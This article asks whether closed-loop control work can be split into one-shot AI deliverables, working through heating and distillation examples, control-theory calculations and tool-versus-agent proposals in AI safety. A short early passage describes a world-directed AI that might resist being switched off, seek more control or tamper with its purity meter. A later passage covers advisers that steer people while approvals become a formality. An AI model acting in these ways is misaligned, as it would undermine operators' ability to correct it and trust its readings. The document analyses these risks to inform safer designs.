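# Closed-loop work and one-shot AI deliverables: whether jobs that run on feedback can be split

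## What closed-loop work is and why AI safety asks whether it can be split

In closed-loop work, later actions depend on the observed results of earlier ones. Examples include running a chemical plant, cooling a data centre and keeping an online service up. Other jobs, such as translating a document or designing a bridge, end when someone hands over a finished piece of work. The difference matters in AI safety because several proposals for keeping advanced AI harmless would confine it to handing over finished pieces. These proposals would rule out a good deal of useful work unless people can recast closed-loop jobs as a series of such deliveries.

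In the control room of a plant that separates alcohol from water, an operator runs a distillation column. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rich in alcohol rises, and the operator tries to keep the product leaving the top at a certain purity. Every few minutes the operator reads the temperatures along the column. If the upper part is running hot, too much water is rising with the alcohol, so the operator cuts the steam a little, waits for the column to respond and reads the temperatures again. This loop of measuring, deciding and acting repeats until the shift ends, when someone else takes it over.

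Control engineers call the column the controlled system. A controller is a rule or program that turns measurements into actions. A small automatic controller may already be opening and closing the steam valve to hold one temperature at a target value, called the setpoint. Much of the operator's job is then choosing setpoints. A disturbance is a change that the controller did not cause and could not foresee, such as a new batch of feed with less alcohol than the last. Delay is the time between an action and the measurement that shows its effect.

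At six in the morning, the operator could instead write down every valve movement until two in the afternoon and go home. That list would be an open-loop plan, a sequence of actions that someone fixes in advance and carries out without looking at the results.

### What feedback does

*The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) gives the textbook list of what feedback can do. It can stabilise a system that would otherwise run away, reduce the effect of disturbances, and make the result less sensitive to variation in the system itself.

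In some chemical reactors, temperature can run away because a hotter mixture reacts faster and so gets hotter still. If a deviation grows by 10 per cent a minute, one degree becomes about 17 degrees in half an hour. A schedule written beforehand can't correct this, because its author would need to know the starting deviation exactly. Feedback also helps with more common disturbances, such as weak feed. An operator who sees the column warming can correct for weak feed without knowing that it is the cause.

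The lower sensitivity means that a controller can work from a wrong model. Suppose the operator wants the temperature 10 degrees higher and believes that one turn of the valve adds one degree, but it adds only 0.8. With an open-loop plan, the operator makes ten turns, and the column stays two degrees short all day. With feedback, the operator sees the shortfall and makes two more turns, which leaves the column 0.4 degrees short, and a further correction leaves it 0.08 degrees short. The operator's belief about the valve is still wrong, but the error now has little effect on the temperature.

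Delay reduces this benefit. Suppose the operator's model is exact and each move removes the whole deviation shown by the latest reading, but that reading is always one step old. A column that starts one degree too hot stays one degree too hot for a step, then reaches the right temperature. The operator, still looking at the old reading, corrects it again, so the deviation runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and so on indefinitely. With a fresh reading, a single move would have ended it. Smaller moves make the swings die out, but they also slow the response to everything else.

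Engineers have long tried to hand over control as a finished product. Bitmead describes the elementary recipe: build a simple model, design a controller from it, install the controller, adjust it and leave. Beyond simple cases, Bitmead writes, this recipe usually fails early. One difficulty is that data from a plant describe how it behaves under its present controller, and a new controller is meant to change that behaviour. The designer therefore has to use data collected under one set of conditions to design a controller that will operate under another, and can only find out whether it works by installing it and measuring the results. An AI that hands over a controller, which is one of several ways to split the work, faces the same difficulty.

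### Why anyone would want AI out of the loop

The safety question starts from what an AI is trying to achieve. An AI has an output-directed objective if its success depends only on the output itself, whatever happens afterwards. For example, a bilingual reader can mark a translation without asking what anyone later did with it. An AI has a world-directed objective if its success depends on the state of the world after it has acted, such as whether the column's product stays at 90 per cent alcohol for the whole of next month.

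An AI that pursues the purity target will do better if nobody switches it off and if it controls more valves. It might also do well by interfering with the purity meter. According to theoretical work summarised in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sufficiently capable goal-directed systems tend to acquire subgoals such as self-preservation and power-seeking, because these are useful for almost any final goal. A system that aims only to translate one page well has much less use for these subgoals.

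Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) gave an early and very plain version of the proposal that AI should recommend actions but not take them. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a group that worried about runaway AI. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then displays that action, with its likely effects and the main alternatives, while an agent executes it. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can take or ignore. Since programmers can usually separate the calculating from the executing, Karnofsky expected that even a very capable AI could run as a tool, and saw no reason why such a tool would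 try to trick its users.

For the distillation column, this distinction is about who turns the valve. A tool could display a steam setting, the operator could apply it, and the tool could compute the next setting from the next readings. This arrangement, known as advisory mode, is still a closed loop, but it runs through a person. A tool could also compute a whole day's settings from the six o'clock readings, which would give the operator an open-loop plan. Karnofsky's definition covers both arrangements, though they could differ enormously in how well the column runs. Yet one of his own objections to the Singularity Institute, which hoped to design an AI with a provably benign goal and then release it, was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops".

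Karnofsky considered the case where a good decision needs data that nobody has collected. The tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more data would help, explain what to collect and why. Over time, people could let it skip review for kinds of data collection that had proved harmless.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extended the idea from a single program to a large collection of services that together give people general AI capability. Each service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, and one of the services is developing new ones. Drexler also uses translation as an example. The system takes in text, returns a translation, and the task ends. Deep knowledge of the world would improve the translations without giving the system any plans for the world.

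Drexler also separates learning from doing. With self-driving cars, a central development system can learn from the millions of miles the fleet covers each day, while each car runs a stable, tested product. The car still closes a loop many times a second, but it doesn't learn on the road.

Drexler also doesn't think that people can stay in every loop. In missile guidance and financial trading, speed and quality of decision favour direct AI control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, so an AI that could make excellent decisions can instead offer people excellent options. A strategy that people approve in advance can still include instant responses to events. Many decisions fall between these two kinds. For example, the steam setting on a distillation column isn't a strategic matter, but an operator has time to think about it.

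A more recent proposal goes further than Karnofsky's, because it restricts how the AI learns as well as what it does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a question-answering system whose only "actions" are computing probabilistic answers. Bengio and colleagues now specify that its central predictor must learn from a fixed body of data, and that the effects of its deployed answers must never serve as a reward. They consider the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments and adapt as it goes, and reply that humans, or openly written and audited code around the predictor, could do the acting instead. They leave the design of a full agent to later work, and concede that training the predictor itself on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to exclude. Scientist AI can therefore do closed-loop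 work only if that work can be split, and it remains unclear what would be lost by splitting it.

### The case that agents win anyway

The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues against Karnofsky that agents will outdo tools in both economic value and intelligence. Some parts of the argument bear on closed-loop work much more than others.

One part of the argument is a two-line proof that an agent can always match a tool and may beat it. An agent can choose to take no action except reporting an answer, which makes it a tool, so it can do everything a tool can. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn where acting does not help, and a horizon long enough for later gains to outweigh the losses from exploring.

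The same reasoning covers feedback. A controller is free to ignore all its measurements, so every open-loop plan is also a (rather dull) closed-loop rule. If V stands for the value of the best available policy, then

V(closed-loop) ≥ V(open-loop).

The superset argument is correct, but it shows only that agents do no worse, and anyone deciding how to split a job needs to know how much better they do. If the model is exact, the starting state is known and nothing disturbs the system, they do no better. For the runaway reactor, the difference could be the whole value of the plant.

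Gwern's economic argument does address size. It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person takes up a share h of the time in each cycle, no improvement in the rest can make the cycle more than 1/h times faster. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program in which human oversight accounts for half the delay. However much the program improves, it can't run more than twice as fast as it does now, and a firm that keeps this oversight will lose to one without it.

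Removing people saves a smaller share of the time in slower systems. If the distillation column takes 55 minutes to settle after a change and the operator takes five minutes to approve the next one, removing the operator cuts the cycle from 60 minutes to 55. That is probably a small benefit, and it will not drive a competitor out of business. Whether people become the slowest step depends on how fast the controlled system responds.

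The person also may not add anything. Gwern points to "advanced chess", in which humans play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players left most of the play to the program but still contributed a lot by choosing among its suggested moves. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made errors, including slips of the mouse. Reviewers who cannot judge the recommendations lose their skills and start to approve whatever appears on the screen. This is a serious worry for advisory mode, and unlike the speed argument, it also applies to slow systems.

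Gwern puts more weight on learning, because an AI that chooses its own data can learn more from less. Suppose a plant wants to find, to within one unit, the highest feed rate between 0 and 1,000 at which the product still passes inspection. Testing random rates would take hundreds or thousands of trials, while halving the remaining range with each trial would take about ten. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind for a toy problem, where choosing the examples cuts the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The gains from adaptive experiments in general are more modest, at 50 per cent or more in some comparisons with an even allocation of trials.

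Plant operators also probe, which means acting partly to learn something that improves later actions. For example, they raise the steam slightly to find out how strongly the column responds. An AI that hands over one finished plan cannot probe, but Karnofsky's tool, which explains what data would help and then waits, can do so through people at whatever pace they allow.

Much of what Gwern counts as action, however, doesn't affect the outside world. A neural network may select which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, or which stored examples to train on, all while preparing a translation. AlphaGo, the Go program that Gwern uses to illustrate the power of exploration, rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. It could do this on a computer because the rules of Go are the entire environment, whereas nobody has the complete rules of a distillation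 column. For closed-loop work, then, two parts of the argument still apply: human approval is a burden, and probing the real system is valuable. Each can matter a lot or very little, depending on the job.

Gwern also turns the Google Maps example into a counterexample, arguing that displaying an action instead of executing it does not by itself take an AI out of the loop. People ask for directions in order to follow them, and when enough drivers follow the same program's directions, the traffic changes, sometimes for the worse. A program that then computes new routes from the new traffic is part of a loop with the roads, even though it does not drive the cars.

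*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) offers a way to place current systems between these positions. In a typical language-model agent, a model trained mainly on records of human activity proposes actions, and ordinary program code runs the tools, stores the memory and controls when the agent stops. Bounded services such as Drexler's would shift more of that control to people, while integrated agents would shift it into the trained system. The paper's case for integration is based on feedback. A model trained on records can describe a procedure fluently and still misjudge what will happen when it acts, and its small errors lead it into situations the records don't cover, where it makes larger ones. Integrated agents should therefore be more robust where feedback is plentiful, but harder to constrain or audit. The argument is based on the systems' architecture, and the comparison is qualitative.

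Some developers are aiming directly at closed-loop work. In *Physical AI* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory defines its field as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback.

### What the RAND comparison measures

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, put numbers on the choice between tools and agents for a whole economy. In "Tool World" AI only ever assists people. In "Agent World" AI systems can replace human workers and researchers, and can multiply. Output Y in Tool World depends on physical capital K, technology A and human labour L:

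Y = K^α (A·L)^(1−α),

where α is capital's share of output. In Agent World a second kind of worker joins the first:

Y = K^α [A·(L + ω·M)]^(1−α).

Here M is the number of AI workers and ω is the productivity of one AI worker relative to one human. Sytsma varied ω between 1 and 10. AI workers also join the research workforce, so technology improves faster.

In simulations running from 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. The median difference was 2.6 points; a minority of runs with explosive growth pulled the average up. In different places in the report, Sytsma puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three, 3.6 or nearly four times the size of Tool World's. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of runs, when the AI workers were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

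Sytsma presents these as modelled extremes, not predictions. Agent World assumes that the safety problems are solved and the transition is frictionless. Tool World grows more slowly largely by construction, because the size of the human population limits it but not Agent World. The factors that best predicted the gap were how many AI workers a unit of computing power supports and how much the economy invests in computing. The equations do not include feedback, so an AI that produced finished translations unsupervised would count towards M as fully as one that ran a distillation column. The 3.8 points are therefore an estimate of what unlimited extra workers might be worth, and are of almost no use to a plant manager deciding whether to let an AI control a steam valve.

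## Four ways to turn a continuing job into deliverables

Suppose a family wants an AI's help with heating its house but doesn't want the AI to run the heating. The family wants 20 degrees by day and 18 at night, as cheaply as possible. A thermostat adjusts the heat pump to hold whatever setpoint someone enters. The AI could write one schedule for the whole week (a fixed plan) or a new schedule every morning from fresh readings (a renewed plan). It could recommend a setting every hour and leave a person to enter it (advice at every step). Or it could write the program that runs in the thermostat and then have no further involvement (a finished controller).

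In all four cases the AI only hands over outputs, so someone or something else has to act when the house gets cold. The cases differ mainly in who or what acts, and how soon.

### A fixed plan

On Sunday evening the AI gets a description of the house, past heating bills, the family's habits and the weather forecast, and returns a week of settings. The thermostat applies them by its clock, and the AI receives no further readings.

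If the schedule lists heat output, such as three kilowatts from six until nine, no measurement affects the heating all week. With constant heat, a house settles at a roughly fixed number of degrees above the outdoor temperature, so weather five degrees colder than forecast leaves the rooms about five degrees too cold. If the schedule lists temperatures instead, the thermostat corrects for the weather. The AI's plan is just as fixed, but a simpler feedback loop runs underneath it. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) describes the typical lower loop in a modern heat pump, where ordinary feedback controllers vary the compressor and fan speeds to hold a setpoint, within if-then rules that protect the equipment. When someone reports that a fixed plan worked well, the plan may have relied on a loop like this.

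There is a theoretical reason to expect a lot from fixed plans. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2014) point out in *Real-time Information, Uncertainty and Quantum Feedback Control* that if all information about an ordinary (non-quantum) system is perfect, every feedback rule has an equivalent open-loop plan. Applying the rule to the known temperature on Sunday night gives the first setting. The perfect model then predicts the next reading, the rule gives the next setting, and these steps repeat for the rest of the week. The resulting list has exactly the settings the feedback rule would have produced.

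Their worked example also shows how easily the equivalence breaks. Let x be a deviation from the target that grows by itself and responds to a control u:

dx/dt = x + u, starting from x₀.

The feedback rule u = −2x turns this into dx/dt = −x, so the deviation dies away. The equivalent plan is u = −2x₀e^(−t), which needs no measurement after the first. But if the first measurement gave m when the true value was x₀, the plan produces

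x(t) = m·e^(−t) + (x₀ − m)·e^t.

The last term grows without limit, however small the error. An error of 0.01 becomes about 1.5 after five units of time and about 220 after ten. The feedback rule brings the deviation to zero from any starting point.

In a house, by contrast, an error in the starting temperature fades because a warmer house loses heat faster. But a cold front or an open window adds a new disturbance, and the equivalence holds only if the planner knows about every disturbance in advance, which no planner can.

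In home heating, occupants cause many of the disturbances. ENERGY STAR, the US government's label for efficient products, stopped covering programmable thermostats at the end of 2009, and its *Programmable Thermostats Specification* cites continuing questions about their net savings. *Destined to Disappoint* (2012) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had reviewed five studies that found no statistically significant savings from these thermostats. This was partly because people found them hard to use, but savings also depended on how people had operated their old thermostats. A schedule presumably saves little in a home where someone already turned the heat down at bedtime. Méndez, Meier and colleagues studied nine years of data from 1,263 Californian households and stress that a thermostat's performance depends on how occupants schedule and override it as well as on its algorithms.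 An AI might write better schedules than most households do, but the household can still change them.

A fixed plan makes sense when little will change before it ends, or when a lower-level feedback loop can correct for most changes. Some failures of a fixed heating schedule are obvious because people get cold and start overriding the settings. Others go unnoticed until the bill arrives, as when the family goes away on Wednesday and the schedule keeps heating the empty house.

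### A renewed plan

With a renewed plan, the AI gets the overnight temperatures, yesterday's energy use and a new forecast each morning, and returns a schedule for the day. The thermostat carries it out as before. The loop now closes through the AI once per renewal interval, here 24 hours. If a cold front arrives at ten in the morning, the AI can't account for it until the next day's schedule.

Engineers routinely use this form with shorter intervals and call it model predictive control. The controller plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first, takes new measurements and plans again. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran such a controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Every hour it planned the next 24 hours and sent the thermostat a setpoint for the coming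 hour only. After adjustment for the weather, the heat pump used 18.1 per cent less energy than with a constant setpoint (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9). The interval is wide, and the saving doesn't isolate the effect of renewal, because a constant setpoint is about the simplest fixed plan and a well-chosen weekly schedule might have achieved part of the same saving.

In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a language model plans the settings for a simulated building. At each step it proposes settings for the next five steps, but the system applies only the first before giving the model updated observations. Fixed rules take over if the connection to the model breaks and no new plan arrives, or if a setpoint falls outside the allowed range. The system then tells the model which action it actually applied, so that the model doesn't misread the next measurements. For the family, a sensible fallback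 would be to reuse yesterday's schedule.

Renewal works well when the important disturbances develop slowly compared with the interval between plans. Faster ones come and go between plans, causing temperature swings within the day. A wrong model causes the same error every morning. If the AI predicts 20 degrees at breakfast and the thermometer shows 18 five days running, fresh readings are correcting each plan's starting point but not the model behind it. The family can catch this by keeping each day's predictions and comparing them with the measured temperatures.

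As the time between renewals shrinks, a renewed plan becomes hard to tell apart from ordinary feedback control. The AI still outputs finished plans, but it becomes less clear that the system producing them has no objective about the house.

### Advice at every step

In advisory mode, the AI gets the current readings every hour and recommends a setting. The loop closes through a person, who enters the setting or ignores it.

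Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. For control, they favour an advisory layer in which the language model recommends setpoints and a physics-based model has to approve them. One reason is that the language-model systems took seconds to minutes per cycle, while the fastest loops in this equipment need decisions within about a second. Another is that the evidence is thin, since 12 of the 15 control studies were simulations and none of the 66 reported sustained operational use. The review covers work published up to March 2026, much of it with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it probably understates what current models can do. But better models won't help a person approve settings every second. Room temperature changes over tens of minutes, so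 neither the model's delay nor the person's matters much there.

The phrase "human in the loop" can obscure what the human does. The best field evidence that Neubauer and colleagues found came from Office-in-the-Loop, a programme in which a language model set temperatures in a real office using heat maps, sensor data and feedback from the occupants. The occupants supplied information but the model controlled the temperature directly, so the programme offers little evidence about using people to check a model's decisions.

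At home, nobody is going to approve a setting at three in the morning. *Information versus Automation and Implications for Dynamic Pricing* (Bollinger and Hartmann, 2018) makes a related point about electricity prices, that rapid changes help only if consumers can respond in the short run. Automation avoids the wait for approval, but it also changes what people do. In a 2025 trial described in Nesta's *The future of heat*, automated control of heat pumps moved about 30 per cent of heating demand out of the weekday evening peak. Manual overrides were rare, at 1 to 2 per cent, and 60 per cent of participants noticed no difference in comfort. The trial did not test advice, because households could override the system but did not have to approve its actions. It does suggest that people rarely intervene when they are comfortable.

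Advice therefore tends to fail when the approvals become a formality. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* adds that an adviser can steer actions by shaping what people believe and which options they consider, and that badly calibrated advice can do large-scale harm even if the AI never acts. Room temperatures won't reveal any of this while the advice is good. Better signs are an acceptance rate close to 100 per cent and approvals that take a second or two. The family could also occasionally insert an absurd recommendation, such as 26 degrees at midnight, and see whether anyone refuses it.

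This form suits infrequent, important decisions, especially when the person knows something the AI does not, for example that guests are coming.

### A finished controller

The AI can also hand over responses instead of actions. In principle, it can write out any feedback rule in advance as a table, with one entry for every series of readings that might occur. Unlike the equivalence for perfect information, this holds even when there are disturbances, because the table has an entry for whatever reading arrives. But with 10 possible readings at each of 10 steps, the table has 10¹⁰ branches, or 10 billion. Hourly readings for a single day would give 10²⁴, more than anyone could fill in, let alone check.

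Most useful rules are much shorter than their tables. "If the room is below the setpoint, run the heat pump" uses only the latest reading, and that one line covers all 10 billion branches. The AI can therefore deliver a finished controller. It gets a description of the house, its records and perhaps a simulator, and returns a short program. The thermostat runs the program, so the feedback loop runs between the thermostat and the house, every minute if necessary, without involving the AI or a person.

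This form matters most to the dispute between tools and agents. Gwern's argument that human approval slows a system down applies to advice at every step, but it hardly applies here, because nobody approves the steps. The work is still closed-loop, but the program that closes the loop can be small, fixed and open to inspection. The powerful AI needs only an output-directed objective, such as writing a program that passes a given set of tests. All this depends on the program being small. If the AI delivered a large neural network instead, the family would have a fixed controller that nobody could read.

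Language models can already do this kind of design. *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a process in which models write control modules for buildings, software compiles and simulates them, and people check the results. The process cut the experts' effort by 40 to 60 per cent. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks. They gave a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra the source code of simulated games and control problems, and the agent wrote programs that ran without further use of the model. The programs beat a standard trial-and-error learning method on 15 of 16 tasks.

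Before it delivered anything, the coding agent had usually worked in a loop of its own, testing its programs in the simulator and revising them. This took under 2,000 simulated steps for one navigation task and about 530,000 for a walking robot. *Code to Control* (2026) describes the same procedure as an algorithm in which the language model writes a controller, receives a record of how it performed, revises it, and finally returns the best version. The family has no exact simulator of its house, so the AI would have to practise on an approximate one or on the house itself. If it practised on the house, the design stage would be closed-loop work with the AI inside the loop.

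*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of inspection. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote controllers for hot steel rolling, in which a slab passes repeatedly between rollers until it is thin enough. It wrote them as readable Python programs and improved them with results from a simulator. The best one scored 35 per cent higher than a simple hand-written controller on the cases used in the search. An automated audit, which would not work on a neural network, then proved three safety properties for all 174 programs in the study's two pools: they never roll the slab thinner than the target, never output a reduction above the permitted maximum and never output a negative one. The proofs cover every valid input on which a program runs normally.

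However, the proofs cover what the controller requests, not the forces that result. In 81 test cases, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written one. It also got stuck in 5 of 42 unfamiliar cases. In one of these, the slab was at 5.400015 mm and the target was 2 mm. The largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm, so the slab was 0.000015 mm too thick for a final pass, and the program requested a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the program repeated the request until the run ended. None of the audited properties required the slab to keep getting thinner. Siboni and colleagues note that a one-line requirement would have exposed the fault, but somebody would have had to think of it. Similarly, a program for the house could be proven never to overheat the rooms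 and still leave them at 15 degrees all winter.

A finished controller cannot revise itself when the house changes in a way its designer did not foresee. Foreseen changes are less of a problem. The second controller that Mulayim and colleagues tested re-estimated the house's thermal properties every midnight, so it could in principle adjust if the family insulated the loft. (It saved 20.9 per cent, not clearly different from the other controller's 18.1, and drew three complaints of discomfort.) But if someone fitted a new sensor that reports in Fahrenheit, the program would receive the number 64 when the house was at 18 degrees Celsius, and would turn the heating off.

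Zhang and colleagues similarly changed how much of the surroundings their navigation programs received as input. Success fell from 100 per cent to between 0 and 11 per cent, mainly because the data no longer had the expected format. One revision by the coding agent, without any new practice, brought success back to at least 98 per cent. In two combat games, where the format stayed the same but the units could see less far, a revision raised success from about 6 to 34 per cent in one game and left it below 5 per cent in the other. So calling the designer back can work very well, but not always, and someone first has to notice that the program has stopped working. A separate thermometer that the program does not use would help them notice.

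A finished controller is therefore a good choice when the loop is fast, the likely changes are known, and somebody is watching the results. It also combines easily with the other forms. The AI could redesign the program every autumn, which would make the controller a renewed deliverable. The Indiana system was a finished controller from the engineers' point of view, although it sent the thermostat a new plan every hour, so the form an arrangement takes depends on which part of it is considered the AI.

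| | Fixed plan | Renewed plan | Finished controller | Advice at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI sees | Records and forecasts, once | Fresh readings at each renewal | Records, a description of the house, perhaps a simulator | Current readings at every step |
| What it returns | A week's schedule | A new schedule each morning | A program for the thermostat | One recommended setting at a time |
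| Who or what acts | The thermostat, following the schedule | The thermostat, following the latest schedule | The thermostat, running the program | A person |
| Where the loop closes | Only in the thermostat, if the schedule lists temperatures | Also through the AI, once per renewal interval | Between the program and the house | Through the person |
| When to choose it | Little will change, or a lower loop can cope | Important changes are slow compared with the interval | The loop is fast and the likely changes are known | Decisions are infrequent and a person can judge them |
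| How it fails | Weather or people depart from the forecast | Changes come between renewals, or the model stays wrong | The house changes in an unforeseen way, or the tests missed a fault | The person is absent, slow or approves everything |
| How the failure shows | Cold rooms, overrides, a high bill | Swings within the day, or the same miss every day | A lasting gap on a separate thermometer | Late settings, or near-total acceptance within seconds |

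## Estimating how much value a split will lose

A first estimate of what a split will lose needs three costs in the same unit, such as the weekly bill for steam. Call them *open* (the AI's plan runs without feedback), *closed* (the best available controller acts on every measurement as it arrives) and *split* (the proposed arrangement). The share of feedback's advantage that the split keeps is

retained share = (open − split) / (open − closed).

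If a distillation column wastes £1,000 of steam a week under a fixed plan, £600 under full feedback and £700 under the split, then full feedback saves £400 a week and the split saves £300. The split therefore retains 75 per cent of the value of feedback and loses £100 a week. A manager needs both numbers, because a split that retains only 20 per cent may be acceptable where feedback is worth £5 a week.

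These costs are easy to get wrong. All three should include any lower-level loop that will stay in place. If a house will keep its thermostat in all three arrangements, then *open* is the cost of a fixed schedule of temperatures. Using a fixed schedule of heat output instead would make the AI's feedback look far more valuable than it is. All three arrangements should also face the same disturbances, which usually means replaying recorded weather or feed changes through a simulator. Otherwise, an arrangement that happened to run in a mild week would look better than it is. Finally, *closed* should be the cost of a controller that somebody could build. A controller that knew tomorrow's disturbances would do better, but feedback can't provide that knowledge.

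### A worked example

The simplest useful model has one number to control:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Here x is the deviation from the target, u is the action and w is a new random disturbance at each step, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number a is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step if nobody acts. The loss is the long-run mean of x², so large deviations count for much more than small ones, and actions add nothing to it. Suppose first that a = 0.9.

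Nobody can predict the disturbances, so the best fixed plan is to do nothing. Each step then multiplies x² by 0.81 and adds 1 on average. The mean of x², V, settles where V = 0.81V + 1, which gives V = 1/0.19 = 5.26. With full feedback, the controller applies u = −0.9x, which cancels what would remain of the old deviation. Only the latest disturbance is left, so V is 1. Feedback is therefore worth 5.26 − 1 = 4.26 per step.

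If the AI delivers a new plan every five steps, it reads x, sets the first action to −0.9x and sets the next four to zero, because the expected deviation is then zero. Disturbances accumulate between plans, so the mean of x² rises from 1 after the first step to 1.81, 2.47, 3.00 and 3.43. The average of these five values is 2.34, and the retained share is (5.26 − 2.34)/4.26, or 69 per cent. With a new plan every 20 steps, the average is 4.16 and the retained share falls to 26 per cent.

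Suppose that in advisory mode the AI reads x at every step, but a person must approve each action, which delays it by four steps. The AI can calculate the effect of the actions already awaiting approval, so it can correct for everything except the disturbances that arrive after its reading. Five of these have arrived by the time an action takes effect, so the mean of x² is 3.43 at every step. Advisory mode therefore retains 43 per cent, less than the five-step plan, even though the AI reads x more often. The plan starts with a fresh reading that then ages, whereas the adviser's readings are always four steps old.

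The figure of 3.43 also depends on the AI keeping track of the queue. If it just recommended −0.9 times the latest reading, it would overcorrect and the system would diverge. With a four-step delay, the system diverges for any correction stronger than about 0.39 times the reading.

The delayed and renewed arrangements follow the same rule. If an action rests on a reading that is k steps old, it retains a^(2k) of feedback's advantage. A four-step delay gives 0.9⁸ = 0.43. During a five-step plan, the age of the reading goes from zero to four steps, so the retained share is the average of 1, 0.81, 0.66, 0.53 and 0.43. For a plan renewed every m steps, this average is

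(1 − a^(2m)) / (m·(1 − a²)).

To retain 90 per cent when a = 0.9, the AI would have to deliver a new plan every two steps. A step may last a second or an hour, depending on the equipment.

If a = 1.1, each deviation grows by 10% per step. When x starts at zero, the mean of x² under a fixed plan is (1.21^t − 1)/0.21 after t steps, or about 65,600 at step 50. Renewing the plan every five steps keeps the average of x² at 3.98.

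| Arrangement | Cost, a = 0.9 | Retained share, a = 0.9 | Cost, a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 5.26 | 0% | Grows without limit |
| New plan every 20 steps | 4.16 | 26% | 56 |
| Approval that delays each action by 4 steps | 3.43 | 43% | 7.59 |
| New plan every 5 steps | 2.34 | 69% | 3.98 |
| Full feedback | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The retained share is almost useless for the unstable system, because doing nothing is so bad that anything else scores well by comparison. Over 50 steps, a plan renewed every five steps and one renewed every 20 both retain more than 99 per cent, yet the long-run cost of the second is about 14 times that of the first. For unstable systems, it makes more sense to compare *split* with *closed* directly.

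For stable systems too, estimating the loss requires both the value of feedback per step and the percentage of it that the plan retains. With a = 0.5, a five-step plan retains only 27 per cent, but feedback is worth just 0.33 per step, so the loss is 0.24. With a = 0.99, deviations fade very slowly and the same plan retains 96 per cent. But feedback is worth about 49 per step, so the loss is 1.92, a larger loss despite the higher percentage retained.

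### When the model is wrong

If the AI delivers the rule u = −0.9x as a finished controller and the system stays as described, the rule retains 100 per cent of the value. If the system changes, the loss depends on what changes.

Suppose a drifts from 0.9 to 1.2, so that a system that used to settle by itself now diverges. The rule still subtracts 0.9x, which leaves x(t+1) = 0.3x + w, and the average squared deviation is 1/(1 − 0.09) = 1.10. The drift barely affects the finished controller, though it would ruin a fixed plan. A plan renewed every five steps does much worse than the controller. Its average squared deviation is about 9.5 if the AI still assumes a = 0.9, and 5.45 even if the AI accounts for the drift, because the deviations now grow between renewals.

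A change in the strength of the action is more dangerous. Suppose somebody fits a bigger valve, and each action has 2.2 times the effect that the designer assumed. The rule now removes 1.98x from a deviation of 0.9x, leaving −1.08x. Each correction therefore creates a slightly larger deviation in the opposite direction, and the system diverges. At twice the assumed strength, the rule leaves −0.9x, and the mean squared deviation is 5.26, the same as doing nothing.

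A designer who suspected that the valve might change could deliver a gentler rule. With u = −0.56x, the cost is 1.13 at the assumed strength and 1.12 at 2.2 times that strength. Protecting against the bigger valve gives up about 3 per cent of feedback's advantage, which seems small, but the designer has to think of the valve beforehand.

Otherwise, someone has to measure the new strength and update the controller. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines a small problem in which either the strength of the action or the penalty for acting changes after the controller is designed. The old controller then performs much worse than a newly designed one. But choosing each action with the updated model, while assuming that the old controller will take over afterwards, works very nearly as well as a full redesign. This suggests that when a job is split, the AI may not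 have to start again after every change, provided that somebody tells it what has changed.

### How much measurement feedback needs

The worked example assumed exact readings. Real sensors are coarser, and a person relaying readings to an AI may report only "a bit too hot". Information theory puts limits on what any controller can do with such readings.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible state. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of one bit, and a switch that is certainly off has none. They prove that

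reduction with feedback ≤ largest reduction without feedback + I.

Both reductions are decreases in the entropy of the controlled system, and I is the information that the measurement gives about the system's state. Each bit of that information therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Suppose the last shift left a switch on or off with equal probability, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, since the switch is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. One look provides one bit of information, which is enough for the controller to make sure the switch is off. If the look gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it provides only 0.53 bits, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

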